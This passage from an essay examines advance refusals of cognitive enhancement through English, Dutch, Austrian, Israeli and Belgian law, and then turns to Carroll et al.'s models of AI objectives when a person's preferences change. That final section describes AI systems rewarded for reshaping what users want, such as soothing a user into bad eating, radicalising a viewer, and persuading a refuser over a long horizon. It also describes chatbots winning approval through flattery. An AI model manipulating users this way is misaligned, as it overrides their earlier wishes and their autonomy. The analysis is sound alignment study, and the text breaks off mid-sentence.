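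Munby held that AE had revoked her refusal by rejecting the faith on which it was based. The document stated that it would bind until she revoked it in writing, but he held that condition void. He thought people cannot sign an irrevocable refusal of life-saving treatment, just as they cannot sell themselves into slavery. Ines's request that her AI hold her to her refusal whatever she says later would fail for the same reason. In a 2012 case about a woman with severe anorexia, another judge said he would have disregarded an instruction to ignore behavior that seemed to contradict her refusal. Ruck Keene thinks a court could strike out such an instruction and keep the rest of the document.

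Heywood (2014), in *Revisiting Advance Decision Making under the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, asks what more AE could have done to make her refusal count, since it was recent, thorough and never withdrawn. But her engagement was good evidence that the refusal no longer held, because she had apparently refused blood only for religious reasons. The evidence would have been weaker if she had also feared infection. People also keep some habits of a religion after they leave it, so a man who no longer believes in Judaism may still refuse pork.

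If Ines refused enhancement only because her church condemned it, leaving the church would be strong evidence that she had abandoned the refusal. If she also disliked the idea of a machine in her head, leaving would be much weaker evidence.

### Who has to prove it?

In AE's case, Munby put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to rely on the refusal. Her father had to point to some reason for thinking that she had abandoned it. Once he had, anyone defending the refusal had to show, with "convincing and inherently reliable evidence", that it was still in force. Any remaining doubt counted in favor of keeping her alive.

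Heywood objects that Munby's rule comes close to presuming every refusal invalid, and thinks the challenger should have to prove that the person had abandoned it. Later law has moved in that direction. In *Re PW*, a case about a woman with dementia, Poole (2021) required the hospital to prove on the balance of probabilities that she had done something inconsistent with her refusal. Ruck Keene also thinks the burden should start with the challenger, though it may shift if the challenger produces good initial evidence. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the refusal fails under Munby's rule but survives under Poole's.

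Poole's rule is the better one for enhancement. Munby worried that a woman would die because of a document she no longer believed in, and death is irreversible. If others wrongly keep Ines's refusal in force, she usually just gets the enhancement later than she could have. The exception is an implant that works only in early dementia, because she could lose the chance to have it during a long dispute.

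Judges have upheld several disputed refusals since AE's case. In 2014 a judge upheld a 23-year-old prisoner's refusal of blood, although the document did not state explicitly that he had signed it in front of the witness (39 Essex Chambers, *Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust v J*). He was a Jehovah's Witness whose self-harm caused serious bleeding. Kitzinger (2025), who observes hearings in the court that handles these cases, lists a 2023 refusal that was upheld despite confusion over its dates and doubts about capacity. In 2025 Poole upheld the refusal of a man whose relatives had alleged fraud or undue influence. These cases show that raising a doubt is not always enough to defeat a refusal. They concerned paperwork, capacity and authenticity, so they do not contradict Munby's view that conduct can end a refusal.

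### Can someone revoke a refusal after losing capacity?

Mrs W, the woman in Poole's 2021 case, was 80, had Alzheimer's disease and was at risk of a fatal bleed from a stomach tumor. In 2001, as a Jehovah's Witness, she had refused blood "under any and all circumstances". One afternoon she told a doctor that she would accept a transfusion if it would save her life and the blood was "clean", meaning free from disease. Half an hour later she said she would rather die and had made her peace with Jehovah.

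Poole held a hearing by telephone that night and decided that Mrs W's refusal was no longer valid. Someone without capacity cannot formally withdraw a refusal, but he held that the rule about inconsistent conduct does not require capacity and that "done" includes things a person says. He gave more weight to her first answer because the doctor thought she had been reasoning when she gave it and reciting formulas later.

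He also relied on her earlier actions. The year before, she had given her four children authority over her health care, except for life-sustaining treatment, although she knew they were hostile to her religion. She did not tell them about her refusal or instruct them to refuse blood. More recently she had asked a hospital to remove a "do not resuscitate" notice from her records, again without mentioning blood.

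This evidence seems weak. Poole accepted that her children's hostility might explain why she never discussed the refusal with them. A Jehovah's Witness can also want doctors to restart her heart and still not want a transfusion. Her two answers that afternoon show she was no longer consistent, but dementia could make anyone inconsistent about a conviction they had never given up.

Poole did say that conduct only arguably inconsistent with a refusal does not defeat it, and that courts should not strain to find an inconsistency. But he added that wavering may itself show that a decision is no longer "fixed". That standard is demanding for someone with dementia, who may waver even about simple facts such as the date.

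Kitzinger describes how a judge in Wales applied this approach in November 2025. A woman of 88 had signed a refusal of any treatment that required going into hospital. Two years later she had dementia and was living in a nursing home. According to her daughter, the woman had signed only to make the visiting nurse leave, and had then said that if she had a stroke, her daughter could do what she thought right. The daughter later persuaded her to go into hospital, and the woman now said that such decisions were up to the nurses. The judge held that the refusal was invalid and told staff not to rely on it.

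There was strong evidence that the woman never really held this refusal. Kitzinger, who has a refusal of her own, worries more about people who mean theirs and later become compliant. A reader replied that her mother had written a refusal and then developed dementia. When a doctor suggested hospital, her mother agreed, but she immediately took back her consent when her daughter reminded her of the refusal and asked what she thought now. If her daughter had not asked, the mother's agreement might have counted as evidence that she had abandoned the refusal.

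Ruck Keene sets out a narrower reading of the Act, under which only conduct before the loss of capacity counts. This would protect the reader's mother, but it could also require doctors to withhold treatment from a patient who was begging for it. In a 2016 case, a judge suggested a less drastic limit. He found that the patient had lacked capacity when she refused treatment, but said her "fleeting" later statements in favor of it would not have invalidated a proper refusal. A reasonable rule would count a later wish as a withdrawal only if it lasted for weeks and did not depend on who was asking. Christie (2019), in *Advance decisions, dementia and subsequent inconsistent behaviour*, calls for greater clarity in the law.

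39 Essex Chambers' *Advance Decisions* (2012) explains that Scotland's incapacity law has no equivalent of these sections, so decision-makers there consider past and present wishes together and must be satisfied that an intervention will benefit the patient.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

In 2016 the Dutch geriatrician Marinou Arends ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with severe dementia. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) call her Mrs Cornel in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's disease. In 2012, after her own diagnosis, Mrs Cornel asked in writing for euthanasia if she could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she confirmed the request but changed its wording to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right".

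In the nursing home she was usually anxious, angry or in despair, and at night she searched the corridors for her husband. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But when Arends asked her three times whether to help her die, she never said yes, and once she answered that this would be going too far. Two independent doctors, the care team and the family agreed that she was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive were met.

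Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her. While Arends was injecting the next drug, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Arends first reported the movement as physical resistance but later called it a reflex, and an anesthetist agreed. Prosecutors charged Arends in 2019. A district court acquitted her, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. The district court held that a capable person's written request can replace her present will, and that doctors need not ask a patient who lacks capacity to confirm it.

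Wijsbek and Nys support the result, although they admit that killing a conscious woman who does not know it is about to happen "smacks of murder". They argue that neither her statements that she wanted to die nor her answers to Arends could settle the matter, because she no longer understood what euthanasia was. Like Franklin-Hall, they distinguish giving up a value from losing sight of it. In an example they take from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, Saint Paul revoked his old values when he converted to Christianity, whereas the values of a person with severe dementia have only "disappeared beyond the horizon". On this view, AE gave up her refusal, while Mrs W may only have lost sight of hers.

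Mrs Cornel had asked doctors to act, whereas Ines asks them not to. Wijsbek and Nys think this difference matters a great deal. Nobody has a right to be killed, so Arends could have declined without violating Mrs Cornel's autonomy. But they think treating someone against an earlier refusal always violates that person's autonomy. If Ines had explicitly refused the implant, they would therefore uphold her refusal even if she now smiled whenever someone described it. Her smile would show how she felt about the implant, but not that she had reconsidered her reasons for refusing it.

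### What should an AI count as a change of mind?

The judges in these cases worked from a few documents and some memories. Ines's AI would have decades of her searches, purchases and conversations, and almost anyone's record that long will contain actions that seem to conflict with a refusal. For each one, the AI should estimate how likely Ines would be to do it if she still held the refusal.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Ines has privately given up her refusal. Suppose also that 90% of people who have changed their minds would read an article about implants this month, as would 60% of people who have not. If Ines reads one, the chance that she has changed her mind rises only to about 14%. But if 30% of those who have changed their minds would book a consultation for surgery, compared with 1% of the others, a booking raises the chance from 10% to about 77%.

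An AI could also go wrong by adding up weak evidence. If it treated ten articles as ten independent signs, it would calculate a chance of about 87%. But Ines may have read all ten because her sister was considering an implant, in which case they are little stronger evidence than one article would be.

| What Ines does | What else might explain it | Evidence that she has abandoned her refusal |
|---|---|---|
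| Reads about implants for years | Curiosity, or a friend who is considering one | Very weak |
| Says she envies an enhanced colleague | She wants the results but still objects to the method | Weak |
| Demands a drug during a bad week | Exhaustion or fear | Weak, unless she still wants it afterwards |
| Takes medicine to restore memory lost to illness | She refused enhancement, not treatment | None |
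| Leaves the church that taught her to oppose enhancement | She may have had other reasons for refusing | Strong if this was her only reason |
| Takes an enhancing drug for a year and recommends it to friends | She may still object to implants | Strong for drugs, weaker for implants |
| Says calmly that she no longer refuses | She may mean only one kind of enhancement | A withdrawal, once its scope is clear |

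Under English law, Ines could withdraw her refusal with a casual remark to the AI, provided that she has capacity and means to withdraw it. The AI may be the only witness, so it should check what she meant and record her exact words. If she says "I suppose I was silly about all that," she could be withdrawing the refusal or laughing at how solemn she was at 30.

### Asking while she can answer

Most of the uncertainty in the English cases arose because nobody asked in time. On any day between her engagement and her illness, AE could presumably have said whether she still refused blood. When Mrs W gave her children authority over her care, the person who certified that she understood the document could have asked about blood. Ines's AI will usually notice when something similar happens to her. If she leaves her church at 48, it can ask that month whether she still refuses enhancement and why.

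Her answer is better evidence than her conduct because she can explain the conduct. She might say that she booked the consultation to keep her sister company, in which case the booking would hardly matter. Or she might say that she gave up the refusal years ago and never thought to mention it. If she has capacity, her answer also settles her legal position, which her AI's inference could not do.

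The way the AI asks can affect the answer. The woman who reminded her mother of the refusal wondered whether the doctor had seen this as family manipulation. Ines's AI should tell her what she said at 30 and why it is asking, without arguing for either side. If she says she is unsure, it should record that and leave the refusal in place until she withdraws it.

After Ines loses capacity, her answers will be less reliable, but her AI can still remind her of her reasons before anyone treats her agreement as a change of mind. In the 2025 case about the disputed refusal, Poole advised doctors to ask family and friends whether anything might have invalidated it. Doctors will presumably want to ask Ines's AI too. It should give them the evidence on both sides, including the times she considered an enhancement and turned it down, because a search for inconsistent behavior could easily miss those.

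## Should refusals expire or need renewal?

Ines might live for decades without doing anything to suggest that she has changed her mind. Her AI would have no particular reason to ask her, and at 85 she could still be subject to a refusal she last thought about at 35. Some countries try to prevent this by making advance directives expire after a few years unless people confirm them. Legislators wrote these rules for medical treatment and euthanasia, where a mistake can kill someone, so not all of their reasons apply to enhancement.

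### How long directives last

In Austria, a binding refusal of treatment lasts eight years, or less if the patient chose a shorter term. According to the government's guide, oesterreich.gv.at's *Living will*, she must consult a doctor again to renew it, which restarts the eight years. If she loses capacity and cannot renew it, the refusal stays in force. The Austrian Parliament included that exception in the original 2006 law, which set a five-year term. The eight-year term has applied since January 2019, and JUSLINE's *§ 18a PatVG Übergangsbestimmung* extends it to directives people had already signed.

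Israel also has a five-year term but makes no exception for people who lose capacity. Its law on dying patients, State of Israel (2005), covers people expected to live no more than six months. They can extend a directive by up to five years at a time, and at least once every five years the government must remind everyone on its register to renew. *Advance Directives in Israel* (2023) points out that people with dementia cannot renew, so their directives lapse. Suppose a man signs a directive at 75, loses capacity at 78 and is dying at 85. His refusal would still bind his doctors in Austria, but in Israel it would have lapsed when he was 80, and his doctors could take it into account but would not have to follow it.

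Portugal's 2012 law gives advance directives a five-year term but keeps a directive in force if its author loses capacity during that time. From 2005, French doctors had to consider a directive only if the patient had written it less than three years before losing consciousness. France abolished that limit in 2016.

| Country | Kind of directive | Term | If the person loses capacity during the term |
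|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Binding refusal of treatment | Eight years | Stays in force |
| Israel | Directive for dying patients | Five years | Lapses when the term ends |
| Portugal | Advance directive | Five years | Stays in force |
| Belgium | Request for euthanasia | None since 2020 | Stays in force |
| Belgium | Refusal of treatment | None | Stays in force |
| Germany and England | Refusal of treatment | None | Stays in force, but others check whether it still applies |

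Countries where directives don't expire may still give old ones less weight. Halliday writes that in Germany the patient's representative must check that the directive still reflects her will and consider whether she would now decide differently. According to the official guidance on England's law, the older a refusal is, the less likely it is to be valid and applicable. These checks take place when treatment is due, by which time the patient cannot take part.

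### Why Belgium dropped its limit

Belgium's time limit applied only to advance requests for euthanasia, which doctors may follow if the patient becomes irreversibly unconscious. These requests used to last five years. According to Summaria Iuridica, legislators decided in 2019 to extend the term to ten years. Genicot explains in *The Law and Bioethics of End-of-Life Decisions in Belgium* that an amendment of March 2020 then made the requests valid indefinitely. An advance refusal of treatment, by contrast, binds Belgian doctors until the patient revokes it.

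Several people, including three doctors, asked Belgium's Constitutional Court to annul the amendment. They argued that people would forget they had made a request, or lose the ability to withdraw it, and that doctors might then end the life of someone who had changed her mind (Cour constitutionnelle, *Arrêt n° 26/2022*, 2022). The government replied that people can easily withdraw a request at any time, whereas renewing one takes effort and people forget to do it. It added that someone can also lose capacity within five years. The court upheld the amendment (Grondwettelijk Hof, *Het Hof verwerpt het beroep tot vernietiging van de wet*, Dutch press release, 2022).

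A Christian doctors' association that supported the challenge argued that it is much better for someone to miss the euthanasia she wanted because she forgot to renew her request than for doctors to kill someone who no longer wanted it. That is a strong argument for letting requests expire, but it favors keeping refusals in force. Doctors do nothing to the patient when her request for euthanasia lapses, but they may be free to do something she had ruled out when her refusal lapses. Anyone who thinks it is worse to act wrongly on an unconscious person than to leave her alone therefore has a reason to treat the two differently.

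A governing coalition in Belgium has agreed to consider extending the country's euthanasia law to people with dementia, according to INTERDEM's *Changing the law on euthanasia to include dementia, or not?* If the law is extended, the age of a request will matter more, because someone with dementia may seem content, as Margo did, whereas an unconscious patient gives no sign of what she wants now.

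Austria has had a similar dispute about assisted suicide, in which a capable person obtains a lethal drug and takes it herself. Her written declaration used to expire after one year, after which she had to repeat the whole procedure. According to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the notes to a government bill of 2026, the Constitutional Court objected in 2024 mainly to the repetition and not to the one-year limit. The bill would let one doctor confirm each year that the person still has capacity, is still ill and is still deciding freely. She would need full medical advice again only after five years, because treatments to relieve suffering would probably have improved by then.

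This division would also work for refusals of enhancement. Ines could confirm hers in a few minutes every few years, and discuss it at length only when the available enhancements had changed enough to make that worthwhile.

### A lapse is not consent

If Ines signs a refusal at 30 with an eight-year term and doesn't renew it at 38, it lapses, but the lapse doesn't allow any clinic to enhance her. A capable patient must agree to treatment whether or not she has ever refused it. Genicot notes that Belgian law requires consent even for minor and routine procedures. In Austria, treating someone without consent is a specific crime except in emergencies, although prosecutors can act only at the patient's request.

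While Ines has capacity, the lapse affects only whether others may raise the subject. Suppose she told her AI at 30 not to bring up enhancements and to turn away clinics that offer them. Once that instruction lapses, the AI may tell her about a new memory drug, but it must not order the drug or book an appointment until she asks.

A lapse can matter much more once Ines has lost capacity. Suppose again that she explicitly refused all brain implants at 70. If the refusal is still in force at 85, doctors must not give her one. If it has lapsed, her surrogate must decide, and might well agree to an implant that Ines seems to want. Under Austria's rule, the refusal would still bind if she lost capacity at 77, a year before it was due for renewal. It would not bind if she missed the renewal at 78 and lost capacity at 79, although she may have felt the same about implants in both cases.

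She may have missed the renewal because of her dementia. In the early stages she could forget an appointment but still explain, when asked, why she did not want an implant. Austria's exception protects people who are unable to renew, so it may not cover someone who could have renewed with a reminder.

A lapsed refusal is still evidence of what the person wanted. In Austria, its weight depends partly on how long ago she last renewed it and how often she had done so, according to JUSLINE's *§ 9 PatVG Berücksichtigung*. Halliday suggests that a directive that lapsed only recently would be "almost binding". Renewal therefore has some value even if refusals don't expire, because a refusal that Ines has confirmed five times over forty years gives her surrogate far better evidence of her wishes than one she signed once.

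### How many refusals would lapse by accident?

There seem to be no published figures on how many people unintentionally let a directive lapse. For Belgium, the closest figure is from the journalist Hope, who reports in *Parliament approves change to euthanasia law* that 7,156 people had to renew a euthanasia request in 2019. This figure does not show how many missed the deadline. In Israel, few older people have a directive to renew. One study found that 3% had completed the form, and in a survey of 720 people over 50, 4% said they had written one.

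Forgetting to renew could end many refusals that people still hold. Suppose everyone who refuses enhancement at 30 keeps the same view for life, but only 90% of those with a refusal in force renew it each time. With an eight-year term, renewals are due at 38, 46, 54, 62 and 70. After all five, about 59% (0.9^5) still have a refusal in force, and the other 41% have lost theirs without changing their minds. A five-year term would require eight renewals by 70, and 57% would have lost theirs.

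These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to miss each renewal. If instead the same 10% of people never renew and everyone else always does, only 10% of refusals lapse. If 90% is about right for a single renewal, the true figure is probably between 10% and 41%.

Suppose that of 1,000 people who refuse at 30, 200 have changed their minds by 70 and let their refusals lapse. The other 800 still refuse, but at each deadline only 90% of those with a refusal in force renew it, so about 472 still have one and 328 have lost theirs by accident. Of the 528 lapsed refusals, 62% belong to people who still refuse. A surrogate who took a lapse as a sign that Ines had changed her mind would usually be wrong. Israel's law sensibly provides that the absence of a directive does not by itself show what a patient wants.

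Good reminders would make a lapse better evidence that someone had changed their mind. If 98% of the people who still refuse renewed each time, only about 77 of the 800 would lose their refusals by accident, and 72% of lapsed refusals would belong to people who had changed their minds. Ines's AI could remind her at breakfast and record her answer a minute later. But if it can do that, it can also ask her whether she has changed her mind, so it has little need to infer anything from a lapse.

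### What if nobody can ask her?

At 85, Ines can no longer decide for herself, and her surrogate does not know whether she still wanted to refuse implants when she lost capacity. The surrogate could mistakenly agree to an implant that she still refused, or withhold one that she had come to accept.

Let p be the chance that she still refused, V the harm of wrongly enhancing her, and D the harm of wrongly withholding the implant. The expected harm is p × V if she receives the implant and (1 − p) × D if she does not. Following the refusal does less expected harm when p × V is greater than (1 − p) × D, that is, when p is greater than D/(V + D).

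| Harm of enhancing her wrongly, compared with withholding wrongly | The refusal should stand if the chance that she still refused is above |
|---|---|
| Nine times as great | 10% |
| Equally great | 50% |
| One third as great | 75% |

Ines may have dreaded having a machine in her head, and surgeons may be unable to remove the implant without damage. If that makes a wrongful implant nine times as bad as a wrongful delay, her refusal should stand even if there is an 89% chance that she had given it up. For a harmless drug that wears off overnight but works only in early dementia, her refusal should stand only if the chance that she still holds it is much higher. Withholding the drug wrongly could deprive her of years of clear thinking, while giving it wrongly would affect her for a day.

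Among the 1,000 people in the example, someone whose refusal lapsed under the 90% rule has a 62% chance of still holding it, which is above the first two thresholds in the table and below the third. Whether a lapsed refusal should prevail therefore depends on the enhancement. A law that makes every refusal ineffective on the same date does not allow for this.

Estimates of p for a refusal made 30 years ago range from about 5% to well over half, which is too wide a range to be much help. Ines's own record is better evidence, especially if she confirmed the refusal shortly before she became ill.

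The calculation also leaves out precedent autonomy. A surrogate who accepts Dworkin's argument for it can count the violation of Ines's autonomy as part of V, but may reasonably object to trading it against benefits at all. Nobody can measure V or D, either. While she still has capacity, Ines can help by saying which mistake she would mind more, and her AI should ask her whenever she confirms her refusal.

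### Exclusions that continue until someone ends them

Many gamblers sign up for self-exclusion, which requires gambling companies to refuse their bets. Like Ines, they are asking others to turn down a request they expect to make later. GAMSTOP, Britain's national self-exclusion scheme for online gambling, lets people exclude themselves for six months, one year or five years, and they cannot cancel early. People who choose five years can also have the exclusion renew automatically.

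A GAMSTOP exclusion continues past its term until the person asks to end it, and she then has to wait another 24 hours before she can gamble. Someone who forgets the date therefore stays protected. Missouri's casinos originally excluded people for life, but since 2012 excluded people have been able to apply for removal after five years.

The fixed term suits gambling better than enhancement. A gambler usually fears an urge she already knows, and a six-month bar may get her through it. Ines at 60 has no such urge to wait out. But GAMSTOP's rule for the end of the term would suit her. Her refusal could continue after every review date until she withdrew it, so that she never lost it by forgetting to renew it.

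### Four ways to keep a refusal up to date

| Rule | While she has capacity | After she loses capacity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Others may raise the subject again after the term | Her refusal lapses and she cannot renew it | People with dementia lose their refusals when they need them |
| Expiry that stops if she loses capacity | The same | Her last valid refusal stays in force | One missed renewal can decide the outcome |
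| Review after a major event or new technology | Someone asks her when her reasons may have changed | Her last answer stands | Somebody has to notice the event |
| No expiry | Her refusal stands until she withdraws it | The same | Nobody may ever ask her |

Fixed expiry is the worst rule for someone who expects to lose capacity, because their refusal can lapse when they can no longer renew it. Austria and Portugal mostly fix this with an exception that keeps a refusal in force if the person loses capacity before it expires. But under that exception, a man who lost capacity at 37 would still be bound at 85 by a refusal he signed at 30, while a woman of 85 who had renewed hers for decades would lose its protection if she missed one renewal appointment just before becoming ill. This is odd, because her refusal would be much better evidence of her wishes than his would be of his.

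Reviewing refusals when something changes addresses the reasons they go out of date more directly than a fixed term does. The Austrian legislature wanted doctors to tell people about medical advances when people renewed their directives. Halliday objects that this cannot fully justify a fixed term, because Austrian law already invalidates a directive if medicine has changed significantly since the patient made it. Applied to enhancement, that rule would defeat almost every long-lasting refusal, since memory implants are likely to improve greatly in ten years. New technology matters only if it bears on her reasons for refusing, so it should prompt her AI to ask her again but not end her refusal.

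Reviews prompted by life events will miss some changes. Ines could slowly lose interest in her refusal between 40 and 60 without changing her job, her religion or her friends. If eight years pass without a review, her AI could ask her whether she still wants the refusal. If she does not answer, the refusal should stand, and the AI should record her silence. This keeps the conversation, which is the useful part of renewal, and removes the risk of losing a refusal by accident.

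The conversation should cover Ines's reasons as well as whether she still refuses. The Austrian province of Salzburg has a renewal form, *Erneuerung einer Patientenverfügung*, on which the signer declares that after careful thought and medical advice she maintains her earlier wishes unchanged. Someone could sign that every eight years without remembering why she first refused. Ines's AI should ask for her present reasons before showing her the old ones, since she might otherwise just repeat them.

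She should also be free to choose how often it asks. Austria lets people set a shorter term for their own directives. Belgium's parliament rejected a similar option for euthanasia requests, and the government later defended this in court by saying that two kinds of request would be complicated to administer. The challengers replied that a computerized register could easily handle both, and an AI that looks after one person could certainly do so.

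### When asking becomes pressure

Asking Ines again can protect her from pressure from other people. The Austrian bill on assisted suicide keeps its one-year limit partly so that doctors can check that nobody is influencing the person's decision. A woman who refused enhancement at 18 because her religious community demanded it may never dare to raise the subject herself. A private question at 26 would give her a chance to withdraw the refusal.

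But asking can also wear someone down. Israel's law requires staff to make a reasonable effort to persuade capable dying patients to accept oxygen, food and fluids, even if they do not want their lives prolonged. Genicot thinks a doctor whose patient is reluctant should not give up too quickly, and should explain the advantages and risks again. These efforts are defensible when a patient may die because she has misunderstood something. A healthy woman who declines memory enhancement is in no such danger, so there is much less reason to keep trying to persuade her.

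Even neutral questions can produce the wrong result if they are repeated often enough. Suppose Ines firmly refuses implants, but on 5% of days she is tired or discouraged enough to say yes. If her AI asks once, the chance of a yes is 5%. If it asks 20 times, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A clinic that accepted the first yes would probably get one eventually, because each no would last only until the next question, and that one yes could lead to permanent surgery.

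The 90-day delay largely solves this. Suppose Ines has to say yes again after 90 days, and her mood on the second day is unrelated to her mood on the first. The chance that both answers come from bad days is then 0.25% per round, or about 5% over 20 rounds. If she had really changed her mind, she would still say yes after the delay.

If Ines agreed to take one short-acting pill to get through a night shift, her AI could treat it as an exception and leave her refusal in place. Israel has a similar rule for medical emergencies. A patient can set aside her directive in favor of treatment by saying so in front of one witness, and the directive normally takes effect again once the emergency is over.

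Renewal can also be a burden. Halliday reported in 2011 that the medical and legal advice for a binding Austrian directive could cost up to 800 euros, and at that time people had to pay for both again at every renewal. The current rule, JUSLINE's *§ 7 PatVG Erneuerung*, still requires medical advice but applies the legal formalities only if the person renews before a lawyer, notary or similar official. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood on principle gains little from hearing the medical facts again, and so does someone who refuses enhancement on principle. If only those who refuse have to pay, attend appointments and explain themselves, some will give in because accepting is easier.

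An AI removes the cost of asking but makes it possible to ask every day. The company that runs it might also sell implants or earn a commission from clinics that do. The review should therefore be separate from any offer, and no one who profits when people accept enhancement should choose the review's wording or timing. It would also be fairer to ask enhanced people just as often whether they are still content, since asking only those who refuse implies that refusing is the mistake.

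Ines may tell her AI to stop asking. It should agree, because she can still withdraw her refusal whenever she likes. Before it stops, it should explain that if she later loses capacity, her surrogate will have only her older answers to rely on, and ask whether she would make an exception for a diagnosis of dementia.

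## Which version of a person do AI systems serve?

Developers train many AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores each thing the system does. During training, the system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that lead to a high total score. If the scores reflect how much a person likes the results, the trained system should do roughly what that person wants. But this works best if the person always wants the same things. Anyone who trains an AI to look after Ines from age 30 to 85 has to decide which of her preferences over those years should determine the scores, and some choices would reward the AI for changing what she wants.

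*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example close to hers. For the sake of her health, Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. In the rest of the example, the assistant's developers have trained it to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her until she eats badly without guilt. She ends up content, but the Alice who made the original request would be horrified.

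### A model in which wishes change

The usual mathematical model of this kind of training is a Markov decision process. It specifies the situations that can arise, the actions open to the AI, and the chance that each action leads from one situation to another. A single reward function scores every step. The AI's task is to find the rule for choosing actions (the policy) with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of periods (the horizon).

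Carroll and colleagues add a set of states of mind that the person might be in. A state of mind includes any preference, belief or emotion that affects her judgments. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can score −10 in one state and +4 in another. The AI's actions can also move her from one state to another.

In their simplest example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The best policy is never to show him any if it is judged by his original wishes, but always to show them if it is judged by his new ones. No policy is best by both standards, so someone has to choose which wishes count before the AI can maximize how well they are met.

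### Eight ways to score the AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in who judges what happens. Let R_start(t) be the value of period t to the person as she was at the beginning, R_t(t) its value to her as she is when that period begins, and R_end(t) its value to her as she is when everything is over. Σ means adding up all the periods. Three of the objectives are:

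- Initial reward: Σ R_start(t)
- Real-time reward: Σ R_t(t)
- Final reward: Σ R_end(t)

The initial objective rewards the AI for giving people what they wanted at the outset. Developers come close to this if they learn what a user likes now and then train a chatbot against that fixed record. The AI can still have reason to influence people, even though their later wishes do not count. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and then loses interest, the AI scores best by drawing him back into conspiracy theories. The objective can even lead the AI to move people away from their first wishes. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike a poet's life once he had it. The AI scores well by urging him to take up poetry and stick with it, however unhappy he becomes.

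The real-time objective rewards the AI for satisfying the preferences people have at each moment. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks roughly follow it, because a click shows what someone wants right now. In Bob's case, the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so over three or more periods the AI scores highest by converting him.

The final objective rewards whatever the person approves of in the end. It resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots. People read and compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind these readers prefer. An answer can therefore win by changing the reader's mind, for example through flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of inconvenient facts. The final objective gives the AI even more freedom to influence people than the real-time one, because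 it ignores how they felt along the way.

| Objective | What it rewards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | What she would have wanted in each period if the AI had done nothing | It cannot count any improvement in her wishes that the AI might bring about, and it can still encourage harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time | What she wants at each moment, provided that her wishes develop as they would have without the AI | It may leave the AI almost nothing to do |
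| Myopic | What she wants now, ignoring all later periods | It still rewards influence that pleases her at once |
| Privileged | What she wants in one state of mind that somebody has picked as the correct one | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | The best outcome available among policies that no possible self finds worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only such policy |

### Persuading Ines over five periods

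At 40, Ines still refuses enhancement, but her AI is persuasive enough to change her mind. In each period, it can either press her to use a memory device or leave her alone. A period of pressure is worth −10 to her while she refuses. One period is enough to persuade her, and each further period of pressure is then worth +4 to her. A period of being left alone is worth 0 to her, whether or not she has been persuaded.

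| Objective | Score for pressing her in all five periods | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 5 × −10 = −50 | Leave her alone |
| Real-time | −10 + (4 × 4) = +6 | Persuade her |
| Final | 5 × 4 = +20 | Persuade her |
| Natural shifts | −50, if she would have gone on refusing by herself | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Ruled out, because it changes her wishes | Leave her alone |
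| Myopic | −10 for the first period | Leave her alone |
| Privileged | −50 or +20, depending on which self somebody picked | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Ruled out, because it scores −50 for the refuser | Leave her alone |

The real-time result depends on the horizon. Over three periods, persuasion scores −10 + 8 = −2, so the AI should leave her alone. Over four it scores +2, and over forty it scores +146. The refuser's objection counts in the first period and the persuaded woman's approval counts in every later one, so a long enough horizon outweighs almost any objection. Even if the first period were worth −1,000 to Ines, 251 later periods at +4 would outweigh it. If a period is a day, that takes less than nine months, and her AI is supposed to look after her for decades. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for cases with two states of mind, where the person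 cannot return to the first.

A short horizon is not a reliable solution either. Clickbait headlines get clicks today but make people distrust a website later, so a system will choose them if it looks only one step ahead, but not if it looks further. Similarly, a myopic AI might offer Ines a pill that makes a dull evening more enjoyable without considering where a habit of such evenings could lead.

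The natural-shifts objective gives a more attractive answer if Ines would have changed her mind anyway. Suppose she would, left alone, refuse the device for two periods and then want it for the other three. Pressing it on her from the start scores −20 + 12 = −8, while waiting and then helping her get it scores +12. Waiting and then helping is close to what her AI should do for her at 60, when she has changed her mind after decades of thought. The initial objective would still score the device at −10 a period, so it would reward the AI for talking her out of it.

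But nobody can observe what Ines would have thought if she hadn't talked with an AI for thirty years. The numbers are also harder to compare than they appear, because the two selves may not measure value on the same scale.

### Doing only what every self would accept

A policy is unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Under the ParetoUD objective, the AI also should not pick such a policy if another of them would be better for some possible self and no worse for the rest.

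Some help passes this test. If Ines values accurate news about surgical risks at +2 a period while she refuses, and at +3 once persuaded, the AI may send it to her. But a single self who objects can veto an action, even if Ines never becomes that self. If the AI could turn Ines into someone who hated appointment reminders, that possible dislike would count against reminding her now. The more ways a person could change, the less the AI may do, and in several of Carroll and colleagues' examples it isn't allowed to do anything. They suggest that where no action is unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

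The rule would also be bad for Ines at 60. The model still includes her state of mind at 30, in which the enhancement scores −10, so the AI could not help her get it. English law allows a woman with capacity to withdraw her own refusal, but under unambiguous desirability, a view Ines gave up long ago could block her indefinitely.

Inaction can also be hard to define in practice. Suppose Ines's AI handles her messages and a clinic writes to her about a safer implant. Passing on the letter may change her mind, and holding it back may keep her refusing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say it calls for extra caution about influence.

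I would not... 

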